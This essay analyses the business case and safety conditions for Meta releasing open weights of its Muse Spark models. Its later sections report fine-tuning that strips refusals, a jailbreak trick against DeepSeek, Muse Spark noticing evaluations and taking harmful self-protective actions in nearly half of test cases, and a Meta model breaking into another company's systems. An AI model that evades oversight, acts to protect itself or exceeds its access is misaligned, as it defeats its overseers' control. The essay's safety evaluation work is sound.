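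### How giving a model away could pay

Two products are complements if making one cheaper increases demand for the other, as with flights and hotel rooms. AI may be a complement to Meta's advertising. If a good model costs almost nothing, a small shop can use it to write dozens of versions of an ad or run a chatbot that answers customers on WhatsApp. The shop may then buy more advertising because each ad sells more.

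There is some evidence for this. According to EconoTimes, Meta said that advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions, such as purchases, at the same cost per conversion. They also increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses. Ambitious businesses may be more likely to follow the recommendations, so the AI may not have caused all of these gains. Meta runs this assistant itself and didn't have to release any weights to offer it.

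Another weakness of the complement argument is that cheap AI helps Meta's advertising no matter who supplies it, and Chinese companies were already giving away stronger models than Muse Spark Open. A shop whose chatbot runs on Qwen can buy just as many Instagram ads as one whose chatbot runs on Muse. Meta's release therefore adds only the business that other free models wouldn't have brought in, mostly from companies that refuse to use Chinese models.

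Outside improvements could be worth more. In his 2024 letter on open source, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them. Open models could save Meta money in a similar way. Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so a method that lets a hosting company run the open model faster would probably work on the closed one too. That would help Meta, which wants to make its Muse agent more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. But hosting companies compete on price, so one that finds such a method has good reason to keep it secret.

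In the letter, Zuckerberg also gave independence from rivals as a reason for openness. He had spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone and didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. The risk was real, since Meta's AI leaders reportedly discussed licensing Google's Gemini in March 2026. But Meta avoided that dependence by training a competitive model, and it would be just as independent if it had kept all the weights private.

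Researchers often like their work to be public, so open releases may help with recruitment. Meta's share-based pay came to $7.7 billion in the second quarter, and if openness reduced that by 1%, Meta would save about $300 million a year. However, there is no direct evidence that openness lowers pay, and Meta reportedly had to offer pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, when it was still the best-known American supplier of open models.

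Hosts can also pay Meta a share of what they earn. Meta had such agreements for Llama, according to a court filing in a copyright case that became public in March 2025, and the Muse Model License gives it a way to negotiate more. If hosts processed 5 trillion tokens a day with Muse Spark Open, about an eighth of what Fireworks AI handled for all its models in August, and charged $1 per million tokens, they would earn $1.8 billion a year. A 20% share would bring Meta $365 million a year, which is less than Meta takes in every day.

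Political goodwill is the hardest benefit to price. Nolan thinks openness gives Meta an argument for government support, and that Meta also wanted to reassure investors that it was still competitive. Friendly officials in Washington could help with trade rules or permission to build power plants, but they can do much less about a penalty from a state court in New Mexico, which was Meta's most expensive political problem in October.

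### The 2024 argument and the paid API

The paid Meta Model API undermines the 2024 letter's argument that Meta could afford to release its models openly because it didn't sell access to them. But Meta still had little API revenue to lose in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue, and everything else, including the API, headsets and business messaging, brought in $1.5 billion.

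In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that training is "a large fixed cost" and that Meta therefore wants to serve "as much high-margin inference demand as possible". Inference means running a trained model for customers. To do this, Meta is building an enterprise platform, led by CJ Desai, that will sell the API, Muse Code and other services to companies.

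OpenAI or Anthropic could give the same reason for keeping their weights closed. Training a model costs the same whether it has ten customers or ten million, so its owner wants as many paying customers as it can get. Free copies make it harder to charge those customers much more than the cost of the computing.

### What Meta would have to earn

Because Meta uses its data centers and chips for years, the sensible test is whether they bring in enough each year to cover their depreciation. The following estimate is for 2026 and assumes that:

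- capital expenditure is $140 billion, the middle of Meta's range;
- two thirds goes to servers and chips, which last 5.5 years, the lifetime Meta adopted for many of its servers in 2025;
- one third goes to buildings and power, which last 25 years.

The servers and chips then cost about $17 billion a year and the buildings about $2 billion, or $19 billion altogether. For comparison, depreciation on everything Meta owned was running at about $25 billion a year in the second quarter.

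| Source of money | What Meta keeps | Extra yearly sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 80 cents of each dollar | $24 billion |
| Selling access to models | 50 cents of each dollar | $38 billion |
| Revenue shares from hosts | 20 cents of each dollar the hosts earn | $95 billion, earned by the hosts |

Meta will probably earn about $250 billion from advertising in 2026, so it would need to increase that revenue by nearly 10% to cover the cost. That is plausible for a company whose advertising revenue grew by 26% in a year, but Meta hasn't said how much of that growth came from AI. To cover the cost by selling access to models instead, it would need a business nearly as large as OpenAI, which took in $10 billion in the third quarter. Revenue shares from hosts would fall far short of the cost.

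The estimate is generous to Meta. It leaves out electricity, staff and interest, and the chips may become outdated before they are fully depreciated. If the chips lasted only three years, yearly depreciation would be $33 billion and the advertising gain would have to be about 16%. The estimate also covers only one year's spending. If Meta spent the full $600 billion this way over three years, depreciation would reach about $81 billion a year, and covering it would take about 40% more advertising revenue than Meta earned in 2026. Two more years of 26% growth would bring in more than that, so the plan isn't hopeless, but it depends on advertising revenue continuing to grow very fast.

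### What an open release adds to the bill

Opening a model that Meta has already trained for its own products costs very little by comparison. If pretraining Muse Spark Open took about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the computing would cost about $17 million. This assumes chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour.

Suppose the extra safety training used as much computing power as the whole of pretraining, which is probably far too high. Suppose also that 200 people worked on it full-time for the 71 days between the closed and open versions, at a cost of $1 million a year each. The staff would add $39 million, for a total of $56 million. Even $100 million, which leaves room for testing and mistakes, is only 0.07% of a year's capital expenditure.

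An open release would be worth $100 million if it raised advertising revenue by just 0.05%, or if it achieved a third of the 1% saving on share-based pay. In this narrow sense the fifth premise is probably true, though nobody outside Meta could detect an advertising gain that small.

The bigger cost is lost sales, which would depend on how much the API earns. If the API earned $1 billion a year and the open model took a tenth of its customers' spending, Meta would lose $100 million. If the API grew to the $38 billion in the table, Meta would lose $3.8 billion. Openness would therefore cost Meta most if API sales became a major way to pay for the data centers.

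### Li's warning and the investors

Wang recalled on the October podcast that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii in late 2025 to say that the new model had to be good. If it wasn't, she told him, "It's going to be very, very bad in financial terms", as Witman reports. Zuckerberg remembered asking Wang at about the same time whether he was sure, since Meta was about to write a check for "$100 billion or $200 billion".

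The story flatters Wang and Zuckerberg, but Li's reported point, which is entirely about model quality, is hard to dispute. Nothing in Wang's account suggests that Li thought an open release would make the investment safer, and a good model could improve Meta's apps whether or not anyone else had the weights.

Investors have worried about the spending for at least a year. Meta's shares plunged when Zuckerberg warned in October 2025 that the company would have to spend even more aggressively, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Zuckerberg defended the spending by saying, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting".

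Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% in late trading after it published its third-quarter results on October 21, 2026. They fell by as much as 7.1% the next day, when the $825 billion in commitments became public. The price of insuring Meta's debt against default for five years rose to a record of about $119,000 a year for every $10 million of debt.

Part of the fall had nothing to do with Meta, since other technology shares also dropped that day. But investors also had a reason to be harder on Meta, according to Moadel (2026) in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*. Alphabet and Microsoft rent computing power to outside customers, whose payments help fund their data centers, while Meta has to fund its own almost entirely from advertising. Investors had already asked Zuckerberg several times in July whether Meta would start a cloud business, and he gave no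 specific plans, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026).

Investors have never clearly rewarded Meta for openness. Meta's shares rose 6% the day it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, although investors were probably reacting more to the model's quality than to its license.

### Whether the spending favors open or closed models

Meta also has less reason to release weights because it has no cloud business. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that people run them on. A cloud company can host anybody's open model and charge for the computing. But when a customer runs Muse Spark Open at Fireworks AI, the model runs on machines Meta doesn't own, and Meta still has to pay for its own data centers. If Meta rented out computing power as Microsoft does, its open models would complement its largest investment.

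Without that, the spending mostly pushes Meta towards closed products. In his prepared remarks in October, Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to earn money from purchase fees and subscriptions, and the enterprise platform to bring in more. Open weights had no part in these plans. He mentioned the two open models once, in a list of recent releases, and promised no new ones.

The spending does make open releases possible. Few companies could train an 816-billion-parameter model and let most people use it for free, but Meta can because advertising pays for the training. Releasing an older model also costs Meta almost nothing. Small models like Muse Glimmer carry even less business risk, because they compete with little that Meta sells.

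To be a counterweight, Meta would need to open its strongest models, and opening those gives up the most revenue. With $121 billion of contracted payments due in 2027, Meta has a strong reason to sell access to its best model for as long as customers will pay. The $600 billion plan therefore makes it less likely to open that model while it is still the best, though Meta can easily afford to keep opening models it has already replaced.

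## Safety conditions on releasing model weights

Axios reported in April that Meta would open its new models only after making sure they added no new level of safety risk. This condition is the second half of the fourth premise. Mistakes here are harder to correct than mistakes in a license, which Meta can rewrite, because it can't take back a dangerous model after releasing its weights.

### What Meta loses when it releases weights

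A company that runs a model behind an API can defend against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who keep making such requests.

Refusal training is the only safeguard included in released weights. The people who run the model decide whether to add filters, and Meta cannot see their prompts or recall their copies.

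Refusal training is also less durable in an open model. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly found that this can weaken or remove refusals at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Companies need PyTorch's customization software for legitimate work, and no one can make it useful only to them.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, a closed model, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the attacks, closed the accounts and notified victims. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to monitor.

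### Marginal risk

A

"No new level of risk" has to allow some risk, since even a search engine can help a criminal. The usual standard is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The NTIA used this standard in its 2024 report on open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting the models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small group planning an attack has a 2% chance of success with textbooks and the internet, and a 6% chance with a copy of Muse Spark Open that no longer refuses anything. If no other capable open model existed, Meta's release would raise the group's chance of success by four percentage points. But if the group could already download a Chinese model that gave it a 7% chance, it would use that one, and Meta's release would not raise its chance at all.

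The second case looks closer to the situation in October 2026, when stronger Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were already available. Chinese models also may not refuse dangerous requests reliably. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing office, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.

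Another good argument for Meta is that its release gave a new option to companies that ban Chinese models but probably added little for attackers, who were already free to use those models.

However, a model weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task. The comparison also lets risk build up over time. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the group's chances by half a percentage point over the previous one, the total increase is five percentage points, even though each developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference.

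The argument also works only for a company whose model is no better than those people can already download. To become a strong counterweight, Meta would have to release a better one, and then it couldn't point to an equally dangerous Chinese model. This may be one of the safety reasons Wang reportedly had for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

### Meta's rules for dangerous models

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated April 7, 2026, the day before Muse Spark launched. By October, Meta was using a Superintelligence Scaling Framework to assess Muse Spark Open, so some of the April rules may have changed.

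The April framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It leaves out nuclear weapons for now because the main obstacle to building them is getting the materials.

Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it one of three risk levels. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains.

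| Level before safeguards | What puts a model there | Rule since April 2026 | Label in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Develop only if the risks are acceptable; deploy only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Stop |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Deploy only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Do not release |
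| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Deploy | Release |

Meta's new rules make the high level easier to reach, but the labels for what happens next are milder. The earlier framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while a model now reaches the high level if it could substantially contribute to one. The change at the critical level is smaller than it looks from the labels, because Meta had promised to stop development only if it couldn't reduce the risk, though "acceptable" still leaves more to Meta's judgment than "stop" did.

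Some of the tests have precise cutoffs. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off an alarm. For biology, Meta cites BioTIER as an example, which tests whether a model refuses requests that could help with biological weapons. The model must respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use common tricks against it. A model could therefore pass even if some of those tricks worked more than half the time. This standard might be tolerable when Meta can watch for repeated attempts, but it offers much less protection once people can run the model themselves.

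The framework requires tougher testing before an open release. Meta has to consider attackers who retrain the model, and it has to train a copy in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable the model could become. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It found that its specially trained copy was still weaker than its closed o3 model in biology and hacking, and at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. Testing a retrained copy gives much better evidence about an open release than a refusal score, because it doesn't depend on the refusals lasting.

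The framework is less clear about marginal risk. In its main cyberattack scenarios, Meta considers how much cheaper or faster an attack becomes than it would be without frontier AI. By that standard, Kimi K3's existence doesn't justify releasing an equally dangerous model. But Meta also describes experiments that compare people using its model with people who have "existing AI models", and by that standard the same release might add no risk. Meta needs to specify which comparison counts, since a model like Muse Spark Open could fail the first and pass the second.

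### The tests of the first Muse Spark

Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on April 28, twenty days after it launched the closed model. Meta concluded that Muse Spark probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help someone cause a catastrophe. It rated the cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower.

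Meta then reduced the chemical and biological risk with refusals, systems for detecting persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behavior over time. With these safeguards, the product gave safe responses to 98% of BioTIER's requests. But the detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model. Outside testers also found a few ways around Meta's content rules, and Meta fixed most of them in the Meta AI app before launch. Someone running the weights might not get those fixes.

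Three of Meta's tests are directly relevant to marginal risk. They measured how well a model could help an attacker overcome the usual obstacles, and compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, where the best open model scored 53.3, and 50.0 on biological threats, where the best scored 56.3. On carrying out an attack, Muse Spark and the best open model tied at 92.0. So even in April an attacker could have found nearly the same help from open models, except perhaps in chemistry. This supports Meta's case for opening a similar model, but the chemistry result shows why an overall ranking isn't enough.

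The first Muse Spark was worse at hacking than rival models. On the first attempt, it solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of professional hacking problems, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. In another test, Muse Spark completed none of the ten longer scenarios. Muse Spark Open is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which was much better at long tasks with tools, so the April results probably underestimate what the open model can do.

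The results for misuse of agents were worse. On AgentHarm, which measures how often a model complies with harmful multi-step tasks, Muse Spark complied 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of these agent tests as a baseline for the future because attackers couldn't connect their own tools to Meta AI, but people who run an open model can connect any tools they like.

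Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* treated API access as the upper bound on the risk the model added across Meta's products. That makes sense for a closed model, since API customers can build their own agents around it. Releasing the weights goes beyond that bound because it also lets people retrain the model and run it unobserved.

### Models that notice tests, and one that got out

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behavior, found that Muse Spark recognized it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had tested before. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three involved dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. But Meta acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that the model was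 sophisticated enough to make the whole set of results look credible.

Muse Spark also only just met one of Meta's own limits. In a test of whether models take harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, it misbehaved in 47.7% of cases. Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate for models above a certain level of capability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. A limit that allows misbehavior in up to half of cases gives little assurance, even if the test situations are artificial.

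In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". The incident didn't depend on Meta releasing the weights, so it isn't evidence against open models in particular. It does suggest that Meta can't always contain a model even while Meta is in charge of it.

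### What Meta did for Muse Spark Open

Meta's plan for Muse Spark Open included extra safety training. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, the company also recommends that developers add guardrails suited to their own use. Attackers certainly won't follow that advice, though a developer such as a bank probably will.

Meta put its detailed results in the model card and summarized them in the release post as showing "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also said the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. The summary doesn't cover how well the safeguards withstand retraining, which matters most for an open model.

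The April results make this question more pressing because if the first Muse Spark probably reached the high level before safeguards, a stronger model from the same family would be expected to reach it too. Meta could have found that the new safety training survived realistic attempts to remove it. It could have decided, after closer testing, that the underlying model wasn't so dangerous, or that existing open models already offered the same help. Or the newer framework could have different thresholds. These explanations would justify very different levels of confidence, and Meta doesn't indicate in the release post which is right.

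Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read the report. The April framework calls for a prompt update to a model's safety report when Meta moves from closed to open release, but it doesn't require Meta to publish the update before releasing the weights. A delay of a few weeks is a small problem for a closed model, which Meta can still fix or withdraw. Once the weights are open, outside experts who find a serious mistake in the report can't do much except warn people.

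Meta also named no outside safety testers in the release post. Apollo's work in April was on the closed model. Any researcher with enough computing power can now test Muse Spark Open without asking Meta, which is an advantage of openness, but these researchers could start only after the weights were public.

### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

The April framework gives the decision to deploy a model to Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, or to a director of alignment and risk whom he supervises. Wang therefore had the power to approve the open models he publicly promised. Meta's board had only a general duty to oversee the company's products and legal compliance.

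In his August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta was "implementing" a structure in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and he encouraged other laboratories to adopt something similar.

It is hard to judge how strong this check is because the essay doesn't specify whether the directors must finish their review before a release, whether they can block one, or whether they will have their own technical advisers. Muse Spark Open was an obvious early test of the plan, but Meta's release post mentions only the framework, not the board.

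Zuckerberg also chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholders' votes, so he has the final say over who the directors are. Directors could still make a difference by asking for evidence and recording their objections. But a director who depends on Meta's staff for every test result is in a weaker position than the outside evaluators Amodei has proposed, who could check for themselves.

### Whether wide access favors defenders

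Some of Meta's critics partly agree with Zuckerberg that wide access makes computer systems safer. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI helps protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models, and that he wanted as much competition as possible.

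Meta's framework is more cautious than Zuckerberg's essay. If a model becomes capable enough at hacking, Meta promises to study whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and to consider giving special access to defenders such as major software providers. Special access could be combined with an open release if defenders got the model first and had time to fix what they found. Meta could have used the 71 days before it opened Muse Spark 1.2 to give defenders a useful head start.

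The cases so far don't settle the question. Hugging Face's use of an open model after its break-in fits Zuckerberg's view, while Anthropic's experience in 2025 fits the critics' view, because the company could stop the misuse only by monitoring its own customers. Neither case shows how many attacks open models have helped prevent or carry out. The attacks they helped carry out are especially hard to count because no developer can see that use.

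Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for biological weapons. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He says that if harmful examples begin to appear, Meta should "adjust our strategy". That would be reasonable for a closed model, but with open weights, the model that helped cause the harm would still be available even if Meta made its next one safer.

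Waiting for examples also fits badly with Meta's framework, which covers only catastrophes whose effects would be immediate or infeasible to undo. By the time such an example appeared, it would be too late to prevent the worst of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to act earlier. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the models would have helped, but Meta reached much the same conclusion about Muse Spark.

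Zuckerberg's better proposal is to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants faster approval of new treatments. Both would help against misuse of any model, including Chinese models, which Meta can't withdraw. But governments would have to put these protections in place, and Meta released its open models without waiting for them to do so.
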